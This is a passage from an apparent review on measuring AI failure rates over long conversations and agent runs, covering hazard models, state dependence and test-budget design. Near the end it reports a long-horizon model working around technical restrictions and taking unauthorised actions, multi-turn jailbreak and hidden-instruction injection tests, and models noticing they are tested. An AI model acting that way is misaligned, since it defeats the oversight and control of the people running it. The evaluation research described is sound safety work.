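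The small loss on harmless questions suggests that five turns of conversation do little damage by themselves. On sensitive topics, later questions may have been harder than earlier ones, because at least some scenarios directed the simulated child towards subjects unsuitable for its age. Arif and colleagues did not test the later questions without the preceding conversation, so the slopes do not separate the effect of harder questions from any effect of the history.

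Most of the decline came from generic refusals and a loss of emotional support, especially in the Llama models. Llama 3.3 70B lost 0.29 points per turn on emotional support but only 0.06 on content safety. A bare refusal to discuss self-harm scores poorly on this test because it can leave a frightened child without guidance. Llama Guard would probably have labelled the same reply safe in Salmani and Lewis's experiment. But for Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B, content safety fell about as fast as their other scores.

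Telling the models the child's age raised their scores but did not significantly change how fast the scores declined. With the age given, the strongest models scored close to the maximum of 5, which left little room to measure differences between good replies.

Arif and colleagues also report the peak drop, which is the first score minus the lowest of the next four. The largest average for any model was 0.96 points. But the average peak drop, like a cumulative failure rate, increases with the number of turns counted, even if the model's scores have no tendency to decline. If a model's score were equally likely to be 4 or 5 on every turn, its average peak drop would be 0.44 points.

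### False premises that build up

Some failures need several turns to develop. For example, a model may accept a user's false belief and then treat it as established in later replies. *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, mentioned earlier, tested this in 12-turn conversations with nine simulated users. Each had one conversation with periodic reminders to stay grounded, one with a safety persona set once, and one with no intervention. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 scored how strongly the assistant endorsed unsupported beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4.

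The reminders lowered the average score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73). The judges did not see the reminders or other instructions, but the assistant's style gave some clues to the condition and may have influenced the scores. A classifier could identify the condition from the replies 56% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

The judges gave each conversation a single score, so the pilot cannot show whether the model became more likely to endorse false beliefs as the conversation went on. A reminder that made every turn slightly safer would lower the score even if the risk per turn had been constant.

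## Does history cause the pattern, or do runs differ from the start?

In Huang and colleagues' experiment, chatbots broke a requirement far more often in later replies if their first reply had broken it. The first failure may have made the later ones more likely. Or some opening messages may make that failure more likely in every reply, whether or not the first reply fails.

The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If earlier mistakes cause later ones, repairing a mistake or restarting the run removes the extra risk. If the task or the user makes some runs risky from the start, restarting the same task leaves the risk unchanged.

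### Two kinds of memoryless run

Suppose half of all runs have a hazard of 0.10 at every step and the other half have a hazard of 0.01. Neither hazard ever changes, so every run is memoryless. The pooled hazard at step t is

λ_t = (0.10 × 0.9^(t−1) + 0.01 × 0.99^(t−1)) / (0.9^(t−1) + 0.99^(t−1))

It starts at 5.5%, the average of the two, and falls as the high-risk runs drop out.

| Step | High-risk share of runs still going | Pooled hazard | Runs that survive the step | Survival if the hazard stayed at 5.5% |
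|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5.5% | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| 5 | 41% | 4.7% | 77% | 75% |
| 10 | 30% | 3.7% | 63% | 57% |
| 20 | 14% | 2.3% | 47% | 32% |
| 40 | 2% | 1.2% | 34% | 10% |

No run's hazard ever falls, but someone who saw only the pooled figures might conclude that runs become safer the longer they last. A Weibull curve fitted to these runs would have a k below 1, like the fits to METR's data.

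The same mixture can also make it look as if one mistake causes another. Suppose that errors no longer end a run, and that half the runs get 10% of their steps wrong while the other half get 1% wrong. Ten out of every eleven wrong steps then come from the error-prone runs, so the step after a wrong one is wrong 9.2% of the time, compared with 5.3% after a correct one. These memoryless runs therefore seem to support both rival views, that risk falls with survival and that one mistake leads to another.

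A more extreme mixture of runs reproduces the strongest association in the agent data. In the software engineering runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. The same figures would appear if 12% of runs had a 40.4% chance of error at every step, regardless of earlier steps, and the other 88% made no mistakes. Real runs probably do not divide this neatly, but the two percentages alone cannot rule it out.

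Demographers have studied such effects for decades. In *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, Vaupel and Yashin (1985) give the example of people released from prison, whose rate of reoffending falls with time since release. The rate could fall even if each person's risk stayed constant, because if some people had reformed and others had not, those still free after several years would mostly be the reformed.

The pooled hazard can even fall while individual hazards rise. In another of Vaupel and Yashin's examples, 95% of a population has a steadily rising hazard and 5% is immune. The pooled hazard rises at first and then falls, because the immune make up a growing share of the survivors. The pooled hazard could therefore fall late in long conversations even if every vulnerable conversation were getting steadily riskier.

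Vaupel and Yashin also describe how an improvement can look like a setback. If developers halved the hazard of the high-risk runs in the table from 10% to 5%, for the first ten steps only, survival to step 20 would rise from 47% to 51%. But more high-risk runs would reach step 20, so the pooled hazard there would rise from 2.3% to 3.0%. A comparison of late hazards would make the improved model look worse, though no run is riskier at any step.

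### True and apparent contagion

Statisticians first met this problem in accident records, where people who have had one accident are more likely to have another. In 1943 the mathematician William Feller distinguished true contagion, in which one accident raises the chance of the next, from apparent contagion, in which some people were more accident-prone all along. In 1951 Grace Bates and Jerzy Neyman showed that researchers cannot separate the two explanations using total accident counts and need each person's history over time. The economist James Heckman credits Feller, Bates and Neyman with the founding work on the question.

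Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, studied the same problem in employment, where people who worked last year are more likely to work this year. He called the two explanations true and spurious state dependence and illustrated them with urns of red and black balls. Each person has an urn and draws one ball per period, and a red ball means that the event happens. The urns can work in four ways, each with a counterpart in AI runs:

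| Urns | Counterpart in AI runs |
|---|---|
| All urns have the same contents, which never change | Every run has the same constant hazard |
| Urns have different contents, which never change | Some tasks are harder than others throughout |
| Drawing a red ball adds more red balls to that urn | A mistake in the context makes further mistakes more likely |
| Contents change at random, whatever the person draws | A website is unreliable for part of the run |

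Only the urn that gains red balls has true state dependence. The urn that changes at random is the most difficult for researchers, because its red draws cluster in time even though no draw affects the next.

Even complete histories sometimes cannot settle the question. Suppose an urn starts with one red ball, standing for a wrong step, and one black ball, standing for a correct one. Each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour. The first step is wrong half the time, and after a wrong first step the second is wrong two-thirds of the time, so the chance that both are wrong is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.

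Suppose instead that each run has its own fixed error rate p, with all values from 0 to 100% equally likely. The chance of two wrong steps in a row is the average of p², which is also 1/3. The two models also give the same probability for every longer sequence, so with one run per task, no amount of ordinary data can distinguish them. An experiment can, because adding a red ball by hand raises the chance of a red draw from 1/2 to 2/3, whereas writing a mistake into the record of a run with a fixed error rate doesn't change its chance of another mistake. The inability to distinguish the two models using ordinary data is one obstacle to a general predictive theory of long-run reliability, which *The Horizon Gap* lists as an open problem.

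In that urn, an old mistake counts as much as a recent one. If the influence of mistakes fades, their timing can help distinguish the effect of history from differences between runs. If only the previous step matters, Rahman and colleagues' percentages give a 5.5% chance of another mistake five steps after a wrong step, close to the overall average of 4.8%. In the mixture with 12% error-prone runs, the chance is still 40.4%. A correlation that fades with distance would therefore rule out differences that last the whole run, but not a temporary problem such as the unreliable website.

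Both causes can also operate at once. Heckman found that past work made married women beyond their childbearing years more likely to work, even after he allowed for differences between them. Methods that handled those differences badly greatly exaggerated the effect.

### Whether correlated errors make long runs fail sooner

*Beyond pass@1* claims that if errors cluster within runs, for whatever reason, the chance of completing a run without an error falls faster as runs get longer than it would if errors were independent. The mathematical argument for this in its appendix is wrong.

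Take two steps that each fail with probability ε, and let c be the covariance between the two errors, which is positive when they coincide more often than chance would predict. Both steps fail with probability ε² + c. The chance that at least one fails is 2ε minus that amount, because adding the two error rates counts the double failures twice. Therefore

P(both succeed) = 1 − 2ε + ε² + c = (1 − ε)² + c

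Positive correlation between errors at different steps raises the chance that a run has no errors. If each of two steps fails 10% of the time, both succeed 81% of the time when the errors are independent and 90% when they always coincide.

The appendix instead gives an upper limit on the chance that all T steps succeed:

exp(−εT − ρε²T(T−1)/2)

where ρε² is the covariance between any two errors. For the two steps that always fail together, ε is 0.1, T is 2 and the covariance is 0.09, so the supposed upper limit is about 75%. The true figure is 90%.

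The appendix is right that correlation widens the spread in the number of errors per run. But if the average stays the same, a wider spread usually means more runs with no errors as well as more runs with many. If 100-step runs average one error each and errors are independent, 37% of runs have none. If one run in ten has ten errors and the rest have none, the average is still one error per run, but 90% of runs have none.

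*Beyond pass@1* also states that correlation makes the chance of failure grow exponentially with the number of steps. But if each step has an error rate of ε, the chance of at least one error in T steps is at most εT, however the errors are related. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, that maximum is 10%, and independent errors already give 9.5%.

Lin and colleagues extend the two-step result to longer runs. Let p_k be the ordinary accuracy at step k, q_k the accuracy at that step among runs with no earlier error, and R_(k−1) the chance of having no earlier error. Then

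q_k − p_k = ρ_k × √(p_k(1 − p_k)) × √((1 − R_(k−1))/R_(k−1))

ρ_k is the correlation between getting step k right and having made no earlier error. Suppose step accuracy is 95% and ρ_k is 0.1. Runs that are still free of errors then get the next step right 97.2% of the time if they make up half of all runs, and 99.4% of the time if they make up a fifth. So even with a weak positive correlation, multiplying step accuracies can seriously underestimate the chance that a long run stays free of errors.

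These results hold the error rate at each step fixed. Survival falls below the independent prediction only if later steps become more error-prone in runs that have made no mistakes. Let the second step fail with probability a after a correct first step and b after a wrong one. Then

P(both succeed) = (1 − ε)(1 − a)

and b does not appear. With ε and a both at 10%, the chance is 81%, whether b is 10% or 50%. If a rises to 20%, perhaps because the context is longer or the second step is harder, the chance falls to 72%. The value of b matters only when a run can survive its first mistake, as in the recovery model described earlier.

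The faulty appendix does not affect the success rates that *Beyond pass@1* measured, but those rates do not show a consistent acceleration either. Two results support the paper's claim. Qwen3 30B fell below the predicted rate on long tasks, and Mistral Nemo did so on medium tasks, succeeding 12.1% of the time when the prediction, the square of its short-task rate, was 28.6%. But on long tasks, only Qwen3 30B and GLM-4.5 Air did worse than predicted. The other eight models, including Mistral Nemo, did better, though some by small margins.

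The predictions are rough, because they assume that medium tasks have twice as many steps as short ones and long tasks four times as many. *Beyond pass@1* reports that some document tasks take a person 45 to 60 minutes but an agent only four to eight tool calls. Average scores, which include credit for partial completion, fell from 0.90 on short software tasks to 0.44 on very long ones, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document tasks. A general tendency for errors to build up would not by itself explain why the decline depends so much on the kind of work.

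### Four research designs, from strongest to weakest

Four kinds of study can help to separate the effect of history from differences between runs.

| Design | Differences it removes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Injected history | All differences between tasks, users and runs | Whether planted mistakes act like natural ones |
| Many continuations from one saved point | Differences between tasks and users | Which part of the history matters |
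| Repeated runs of one task | Differences between tasks and users | Which part of the history matters, and whether a mistake is a cause or a symptom of trouble |
| Statistical adjustment | Differences that the researcher measures or that last the whole run | Differences that come and go during a run |

Injecting mistakes into the history gives the strongest evidence because the researchers decide which runs contain a mistake, so the difficulty of the task cannot explain the result. The running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues is the clearest example. But models tend to make natural mistakes on the confusing parts of a problem, and a model may find its own wrong answer more plausible than one a researcher wrote. A planted mistake might therefore be easier to notice than a natural one and do less damage, or it might be so odd that it disrupts the model more. Pakhomov and colleagues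 came closer to natural conditions by starting from wrong values that agents had entered themselves.

Injecting a mistake also measures only how much damage a mistake does once it is there. To estimate what share of real failures come from earlier mistakes, researchers would need to know how often such mistakes occur and how long they remain.

A second approach is to save the complete state of a run, including the context and any files or databases, and let the model continue from it many times. The share that fail is a direct estimate of the risk of failure after that history. Lin and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for late steps, which few ordinary runs reach. Suppose two runs of the same task have reached step 30, and one contains a mistake. If 40 of 100 continuations fail from the run with the mistake and 15 of 100 from the other, the task cannot explain the difference. The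 mistake also arose naturally. But the two runs probably differ in their plans and context lengths too, so the mistake may not be the cause. Removing the mistake from a copy of the run that contains it and continuing again would test this.

Repeating a task from the beginning is easier and more informative for AI systems than for people. Two runs of the same model on the same task start with the same parameters and context, whereas two patients can differ in ways that no doctor has measured. If one run later has a higher hazard than the other, something during the run must have caused the difference, unless the task used a live website or the model was updated without notice. That is path-dependence, but the cause need not be a mistake. In one run, the model may have chosen a reasonable plan that happened to involve harder steps.

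Statistical adjustment is the weakest approach, because it relies on the researcher knowing what to adjust for. In Heckman's version, a regression predicts the current event from past events and gives each person a separate baseline. The baselines keep lasting differences between people from looking like effects of the past, but anything that changes during the period can still mislead, as with the urn whose contents change at random.

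### Repeated runs of household tasks

Lin and colleagues measured how strongly errors within a run are linked. They had two small open-weight models do chores in ALFWorld, a simulated household, with at most 50 steps per run. Qwen3.5-9B completed 512 runs and Llama 3.1 8B completed 416, so each model averaged three or four runs of each of 134 games. The simulation's built-in software calculates how many steps remain to the goal, so every action has an exact score.

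The table gives the correlation between getting a step right and having made no earlier error, using only comparisons between runs of the same game. The 95% intervals are in brackets.

| What counts as a correct step | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| It does not move further from the goal | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.02 (−0.01 to 0.05) |
| The simulation allows the action | 0.18 (0.12 to 0.24) | 0.27 (0.20 to 0.33) |
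| It moves closer to the goal | 0.40 (0.30 to 0.48) | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.40) |

Errors clustered even among runs of the same game. Lin and colleagues attribute this to errors propagating from one step to the next. For Qwen3.5-9B, however, the size of the correlation varied tenfold depending on how an error was defined. Under the loosest definition, about 96% of Llama's steps counted as correct, leaving few errors to correlate. Under the strictest, searching several empty cupboards counts as a string of errors, even if searching them was sensible.

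Some games were also harder than others, which accounted for more than half of Qwen3.5-9B's correlation on the loosest definition. The correlation was 0.079 across all runs and 0.035 within games.

These runs also confirm the direction of the correlation argument, since correlated errors left more runs error-free than independent errors would have. Multiplying Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy at each step, which assumes independent errors, predicts that 49% of runs would be error-free through step 20 and 14% through step 50. The observed figures were 62% and 27%.

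Lin and colleagues ran a second experiment that removed most of the ways one error could lead to another. They gave a model sets of four unrelated questions, either in one conversation or in separate ones. The correlation between errors was close to zero in three of the four conditions and 0.09 for maths questions in a shared conversation. Sharing a conversation therefore had little effect by itself when no question depended on an earlier answer. This fits the idea that mistakes spread mainly when later steps build on them, though Lin and colleagues consider the result too weak to establish a mechanism.

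### Failing runs grow longer because they fail

In ALFWorld, 201 of Qwen3.5-9B's runs contained a step that moved away from the goal, and only 10% of those runs succeeded. The overall success rate was 51%, which implies about 78% for runs without such a step. The difference looks like strong evidence that one mistake ruins a run, especially since the agent got back to where it was before the error in about 60% of cases.

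But part of the difference would appear even if the mistakes were harmless, because a successful run stops when it reaches the goal, while a failing one continues until it runs out of steps. Runs averaged 16 steps on the easiest type of chore, where 97% succeeded, and 46 steps on the hardest, where 14% did. If every step had the same 3% chance of a harmless mistake, 39% of 16-step runs would contain one, compared with 75% of 46-step runs. Since the longer runs mostly failed, mistakes would be far more common in failed runs.

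The same problem affects any comparison between long and short runs. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80, so a run's length is often a result of its errors. Lin and colleagues saw this in a question-answering test that limited runs to six steps. Runs that finished in three steps succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 13% for runs that reached the limit, partly because many of those never gave an answer. Agents that could not find the answer kept searching, so the length of these runs did not necessarily cause their failure.

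Researchers can avoid most of this problem by comparing runs at the same step and counting only those still going, which is how a hazard is calculated. Measuring progress as a fraction of the finished run brings the problem back, because the halfway point is step 8 in a 16-step success and step 25 in a failure that uses all 50 steps.

### Three attempts at each Toolathlon task

*The Tool Decathlon* (2025) introduced Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks in software such as Gmail, Notion and Kubernetes. It reports that for most models, more tool-call errors went with lower success. Errors may cause failure, or hard tasks may cause both. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, tried to separate these explanations by comparing repeated runs of the same model on the same task. The study used about 7,000 runs from 22 models, with three attempts per task.

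Of 2,286 combinations of a model and a task, 65% failed all three runs, 12.5% succeeded in all three and 22.5% had mixed results. The overall success rate was about 24%, and if every combination had that same chance of success on each run, 54% would have had mixed results. These figures imply that about 58% of the variation in outcomes came from which model attempted which task, which was fixed before the runs began. The other 42% arose between runs of the same combination, but that includes the chance variation that memoryless runs would also have.

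Lee focused on the combinations with mixed results. For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs, leaving out runs by the same family of models, and counted a call to any other tool as a deviation. After one deviation, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be a deviation (95% interval 20.2 to 25.2), compared with a baseline rate of 18.1%. The estimate uses 35,045 pairs of consecutive calls. It gives each run its own baseline, as Heckman recommended, so a lasting tendency of some runs to deviate cannot explain the increase.

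However, a deviation is not necessarily a mistake. An agent that opens a spreadsheet with an unusual tool will probably use that tool several times in a row, whether or not it was a good choice, and the separate baselines cannot remove such temporary clustering. The effect was almost as large in runs that succeeded (20.7 points) as in runs that failed (24.7 points), which suggests that most of it reflects normal tool use rather than a progression towards failure.

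The separate baselines also bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Each deviation raises the run's own average, which makes its other calls look unusually conventional. With about 23 pairs of calls per run, this probably lowers the estimate by around five points. The clustering is therefore real, but its cause is uncertain.

Lee also compared the tools that successful and failed runs had used by various points, measuring how similar they were to the usual set. This similarity is the number of tools in both sets divided by the number in at least one, so it ranges from 0 to 1. Halfway through, successful and failed runs differed by only 0.012, which could be chance. The gap was 0.015 three-quarters of the way through and 0.039 at the end. Lee concludes that runs drift away from the usual path gradually and that the drift causes them to fail.

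The late gap is good evidence against the idea that one wrong choice at the start decides most runs. But it would also appear if agents turned to unusual tools because they were already in trouble. The points are also fractions of each run's final length, so the comparison may match an early step in a short run with a much later step in a long one. Lee found a similar overall difference after adjusting for length, but that adjustment does not show whether the trouble or the unusual tools came first.

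Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs with the lowest similarity, three-quarters of the way through, would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. This is a projection from the fitted relationship, not an experimental result. Even if deviations were only a symptom, a restart might help by giving the agent another chance. Across the combinations with mixed results, the average run succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 44.9% for the runs Lee would restart.

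Lee accepts that something unmeasured in each run could cause both the deviations and the failures, and proposes an experiment to test this. Researchers would copy each run at the point where drift becomes visible, then leave one copy alone, steer another back towards the usual tools, and restart a third. If the steered copies succeeded more often than those left alone, unusual tool choices would be part of the cause. If only the restarted runs did better, the cause would probably be something else in the history.

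## What each kind of risk demands of a testing budget

Anyone measuring how often a model fails can run only a limited number of turns, split into many short conversations or a few long ones. The better choice depends on whether the hazard is memoryless or path-dependent, and a poor choice can make an unreliable model look reliable.

### The rule of three

If failure is memoryless, only the total number of turns matters. With a hazard of λ per turn, the chance of getting through n turns without a failure is (1 − λ)^n, whether the turns belong to one conversation or to thousands. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, that number has to fall to 5%, which gives

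n = ln 0.05/ln(1 − λ) ≈ 3/λ

At a hazard of 0.001, the exact figure is 2,995 turns. A tester could run 3,000 one-turn conversations, 60 conversations of 50 turns, or one conversation of 3,000 turns.

Doctors use the same arithmetic in reverse. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) warns surgeons that an operation can be risky even if nothing has gone wrong yet. If none of n patients has had a complication, the risk could still be as high as about 3/n, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. This rule of three works well for more than 30 patients. A model that gets through 3,000 turns without a failure could still have a hazard of 0.001 per turn.

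A test that allows no failures will often reject a good model. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, gives lengths for tests that allow some failures. To show with 95% confidence that the hazard is no higher than 0.001 per turn, a tester needs 3,000 turns with no failures, 4,740 with at most one, or 7,750 with at most three. A model with half the permitted hazard would pass the 3,000-turn test only 22% of the time and the 7,750-turn test 46% of the time.

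The rule of three requires independent trials with a constant probability, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* notes. Turns within a conversation may not meet that condition, but whole conversations can, if the tester draws them at random from the same kind of use. If 300 conversations of 50 turns all end without a failure, the rule gives an upper bound of about 1% on the share of such conversations that fail, however the hazard changes from turn to turn. That test takes 15,000 turns. A tester who used five-turn conversations would need about as many turns to reach the same conclusion, and would also have to assume a constant hazard.

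### Many units for a short time

Reliability engineers often assume that failures are memoryless. When the failure rate is constant, NIST treats one tool running for 1,000 hours as equivalent to ten tools running for 100 hours each, and the ten tools finish in a tenth of the time. The assumption is reasonable for the long middle part of many products' lives. The failure rate starts high and falls as defective units drop out, then rises near the end of the products' lives as parts wear out.

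The engineer Schenkelberg (2017) complains that people still use this reasoning where it doesn't apply. Adding a second unit to a 1,000-hour test does not show what happens in the second 1,000 hours of use.

*On the Performance of Weibull Life Tests Based on Exponential Life Testing* (Samaniego and Chong, 1999) describes a life test that assumes a constant failure rate. An engineer runs 28 units, stops at the 14th failure, and uses the total running time to decide whether the average life is 1,000 hours or only 500. If the failure rate is in fact constant, a product with an average life of 500 hours passes as a 1,000-hour product about 10% of the time. If lifetimes instead follow a Weibull curve with k = 1.5, where the failure rate rises with age, it passes 46% of the time, and at k = 3 it passes 98.5% of the time. This happens because the 28 units together build up many hours of running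 before most of them are old enough to wear out.

A falling failure rate has the opposite effect. According to NASA workshop slides (2023), an estimate based on a constant rate is then an upper bound.

### Three ways to fail in 250 turns

The same problem arises when conversations can enter a bad state. In the three-state model described earlier, without recovery, a conversation enters that state with probability q = 0.02 at each turn, and from the next turn on it fails with probability b = 0.05 per turn.

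A conversation can survive N turns by never entering the bad state, which has probability (1 − q)^N. It can also enter the bad state at turn k and survive the remaining N − k turns, which has probability q(1 − q)^(k−1)(1 − b)^(N−k). Adding up these probabilities for every k from 1 to N, together with the first one, gives the total chance of survival. Subtracting that from 1 gives

P(fail by N) = 1 − [b(1 − q)^N − q(1 − b)^N]/(b − q)

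provided that b and q differ. The result is 0.93% for a five-turn conversation and 44% for a 50-turn one. With 250 turns to spend, 50 conversations of five turns show at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.9907^50, or 37%. Five conversations of 50 turns do so with probability 1 − 0.556^5, or 95%.

The table compares this with two other kinds of risk. One is a constant hazard of 1% per turn. In the other, one task in five has a constant hazard of 5% per turn, the rest have none, and every conversation uses a different task. Each figure is the chance of seeing at least one failure.

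| Test plan | Constant hazard | Bad state without recovery | One risky task in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 conversations of 1 turn | 92% | 0% | 92% |
| 50 of 5 turns | 92% | 37% | 90% |
| 25 of 10 turns | 92% | 61% | 88% |
| 10 of 25 turns | 92% | 86% | 79% |
| 5 of 50 turns | 92% | 95% | 64% |
| 1 of 250 turns | 92% | 99% | 20% |

Long conversations are best for revealing a bad state that takes time to develop. When the risk differs between tasks, short conversations are better because the same budget covers more tasks. A tester who chooses a safe task learns nothing more by continuing for 250 turns. In Wan and colleagues' API chains, most failures on the longest chains came from two of nine simulated services, so a tester who tried only a few services could easily have missed both.

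Short tests also give the wrong forecast for long conversations. In the bad-state example, if a tester knew that exactly 0.93% of five-turn conversations fail and assumed a constant hazard, they would expect 9% of 50-turn conversations to fail, but 44% do. Running more five-turn conversations would not correct the error. In the example where one task in five is risky, one-turn tests show a hazard of 1%. If that hazard were constant, 39% of 50-turn conversations would fail, but only 18% do.

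Recovery makes conversation length matter less. If a conversation in the bad state recovered with probability 0.25 per turn, the five-turn plan would reveal a failure 31% of the time and the 50-turn plan 52%.

In these comparisons, every turn costs the same, but a model usually rereads the whole conversation at each turn. If every turn adds the same amount of text, five conversations of 50 turns require 8.5 times as much reading as 50 conversations of five turns. With the reading required for those five long conversations, a tester could instead run 425 five-turn conversations, which would show at least one failure 98% of the time even in the bad-state example. Discounts for text that the model has recently read narrow this gap. Short conversations can therefore be the cheaper way to discover that a failure exists, as long as it can happen within five turns, but they cannot show how high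 the hazard is at turn 50.

Finding out which kind of risk a model has takes more data than finding one failure. NIST advises engineers to observe at least ten exact failure times before trusting an estimate of the Weibull k. In the bad-state example, observing ten failures would take about 23 conversations of 50 turns, or more than 1,000 of five turns.

### Starting from a bad state

In that example, a conversation takes 50 turns on average to enter the bad state, and the tester spends most of a long test waiting for this to happen. Starting in the bad state takes fewer turns. The tester writes that state into the context, or restores it from an earlier run, and lets the model continue. If the chance of failure is 5% per turn, 59 turns are enough for a 95% chance of seeing one. Ding and colleagues did something similar for persona drift when they questioned copies of long coding sessions.

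The extra failures help because the precision of an estimate depends mainly on how many failures the tester sees. NIST notes that an engineer learns more from five failures among ten units than from two failures among 1,000.

However, the 5% failure rate from the test applies only to conversations already in the bad state. If other conversations cannot fail, the hazard in real use is that rate multiplied by the share of surviving conversations in the bad state. About 7% of surviving conversations are in the bad state when turn 5 begins, so the hazard at that turn is 0.36%. By turn 50 the share is 34% and the hazard is 1.7%. Reporting 5% as the hazard in real use would overstate it 14-fold at turn 5 and threefold at turn 50.

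The tester can estimate that share from ordinary conversations. Out of fifty conversations of five turns each, about five would enter the bad state, but on average only half a failure would occur, so the share is easier to measure than the failure rate. This works only if the tester can recognise the bad state before it causes a failure. A wrong number in a ledger is easy to spot, but a false belief about what the user wants may leave no obvious sign.

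In the failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues studied, this gap between the first fault and the visible symptom had a median of 67% of the run's length. The gap was that long partly because they dated the symptom to the final wrong answer or the end of the run. Still, a test that stopped halfway through would have missed at least half of these failures, unless the tester also checked the agent's beliefs and plans.

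### Rare failures and stress tests

Some failures are too rare to find by ordinary sampling. By the rule of three, testing for a failure rate of one in a billion takes 3 billion trials. A system with more than a billion users could still produce many such failures. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) estimates their probability with importance sampling. The tester samples replies from an altered distribution in which failures are common, then weights each reply by how likely the original model was to write it.

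Suppose the original model writes a certain harmful reply once in a million attempts, and the altered distribution produces it once in 100. Each appearance then counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. Ten appearances in 1,000 samples give an estimate of one in a million, which matches the original model's rate.

The method can give a badly wrong estimate if the altered distribution rarely produces one type of failure. Suppose the original model also writes a second harmful reply twice in a million attempts, but the altered distribution produces it only once in 10 million. A test of 1,000 samples will almost certainly not include that reply, and the estimate will then miss two-thirds of the risk. If the reply does appear, it counts as 20 failures and pushes the estimate to about 2%, thousands of times too high. The method also estimates the risk after only one fixed prompt, so the tester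 still needs to know how often users create that situation.

Engineers face a similar problem when they run parts hot to make them fail sooner. According to NIST, raising the temperature from 25°C to 125°C can speed up failure 133-fold or 17,597-fold, depending on a property of the chemical reaction that causes it. Each kind of failure has its own factor, and too much stress can cause failures that would never happen in normal use. Testing an AI with a hostile simulated user or a context full of planted mistakes is a similar kind of stress test. Engineers often have an equation, based on physics or chemistry, for converting the result to normal conditions, but AI testers have no established equivalent.

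### Getting the starting state wrong

An unrealistic starting state makes the prediction wrong even if the tester multiplies by the right share. In the bad-state example, 44% of 50-turn conversations fail. If a planted mistake were twice as harmful as a natural one, b would appear to be 10%, and the tester would predict that 55% fail. If the model detected planted mistakes more easily and b appeared to be 2.5%, the tester would predict 31%.

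Saving states from real runs avoids artificial mistakes, but it can introduce another bias if the tester saves them only from runs that failed. Suppose that 90% of bad states are mild and lead to failure 20% of the time, while 10% are severe and lead to failure 80% of the time. Overall, 26% of bad states lead to failure. But 31% of the failed runs had a severe state, so a tester who restarted from the states saved from failed runs would see 38% fail, about one and a half times the true rate.

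It is also hard to tell which step caused a run to fail. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted two coding agents from reconstructed points in 107 failed runs and estimated the agent's chance of completing the task from each point. They also asked four leading AI models to mark the first mistake in the runs. For 66% of the marks, the agent's chance of success did not drop at the marked step, and only 7 of 188 answers named the decisive step. A tester who used such marks to choose starting states would often start before anything had gone wrong or after the damage had happened.

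Human labels have a related problem. In 37 of 88 runs, Wang and colleagues traced the first fault to a step before the one human annotators had marked as decisive. Restarting just before the marked step would carry the earlier fault into the new run, so a tester who corrected the marked step might conclude that correcting mistakes does little good.

### A model that outlasted its tests

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes what can happen when tests are shorter than real use. The company had given some staff access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods. The model sometimes worked around technical restrictions and took actions nobody had authorised, which earlier evaluations had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations and safeguards, and then restored limited access.

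OpenAI concluded that the runs in an evaluation should match real use in their length and in how that length varies. The variation matters when risk builds up during a run. Suppose conversations follow the bad-state example, and 90% of them last five turns while the other 10% last 50. Overall, 5.3% fail, and the long conversations account for 84% of the failures. The average length is 9.5 turns, but a test in which every conversation lasted ten turns would find a failure rate of only 3.7%.

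Runs on common agent benchmarks are much shorter than the longest real sessions. The runs that Rahman and colleagues collected averaged 28 steps on SWE-bench (software repairs), 33 on TerminalBench (command-line work) and 10 on BixBench (biological data analysis). The longest of these runs had 200 steps, while one of Ding and colleagues' coding sessions had 9,643.

OpenAI's explanation partly fits a constant hazard, since a model that works for longer has more chances to do something unwanted. But OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, which is evidence that the hazard rises. When OpenAI trained the model to remember instructions better, the model stayed within its limits for longer. OpenAI gives no failure rates, so the size of the effect is unknown.

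OpenAI built some of its new evaluations from the incidents, and it reports that better results on them went with safer behaviour in use. It also replayed a small set of the original situations with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before. The replays did not always lead to the same action, partly because of chance and partly because OpenAI could not reconstruct every situation exactly. Tests built from known incidents cannot reveal new kinds of failure. To find those, OpenAI relies on limited, closely monitored use before wider release.

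### Long runs in 2026 system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report published with the model, describes a safety test in which automated attackers seek harmful help over several turns and adapt to the model's answers. The model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the model would pass 37% of the time at a budget of 100. If attackers always succeeded at 1% of their goals and never at the rest, it would pass 99% of the time at any budget. The test can therefore help separate constant risk from differences between goals, but it counts attempts rather than turns, so it does not show whether the hazard rises within a conversation.

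Another test measures resistance to malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other material that an agent reads. The model resisted 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. If the outcome of each attack were independent of the others, the model would resist 100 attacks in a row 81% of the time, compared with 2% for its predecessor. But an agent that had already followed one hidden instruction might be more likely to follow the next, and an average success rate per attack would not measure that effect.

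OpenAI tested its models on realistic agent work by simulating more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. By the rule of three, a behaviour that never appeared in 54,000 independent tasks could still occur in up to one task in 18,000. That limit assumes the model behaves in the simulation as it would in real use, and OpenAI lists the model's awareness of being tested as a limitation. OpenAI also warns that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

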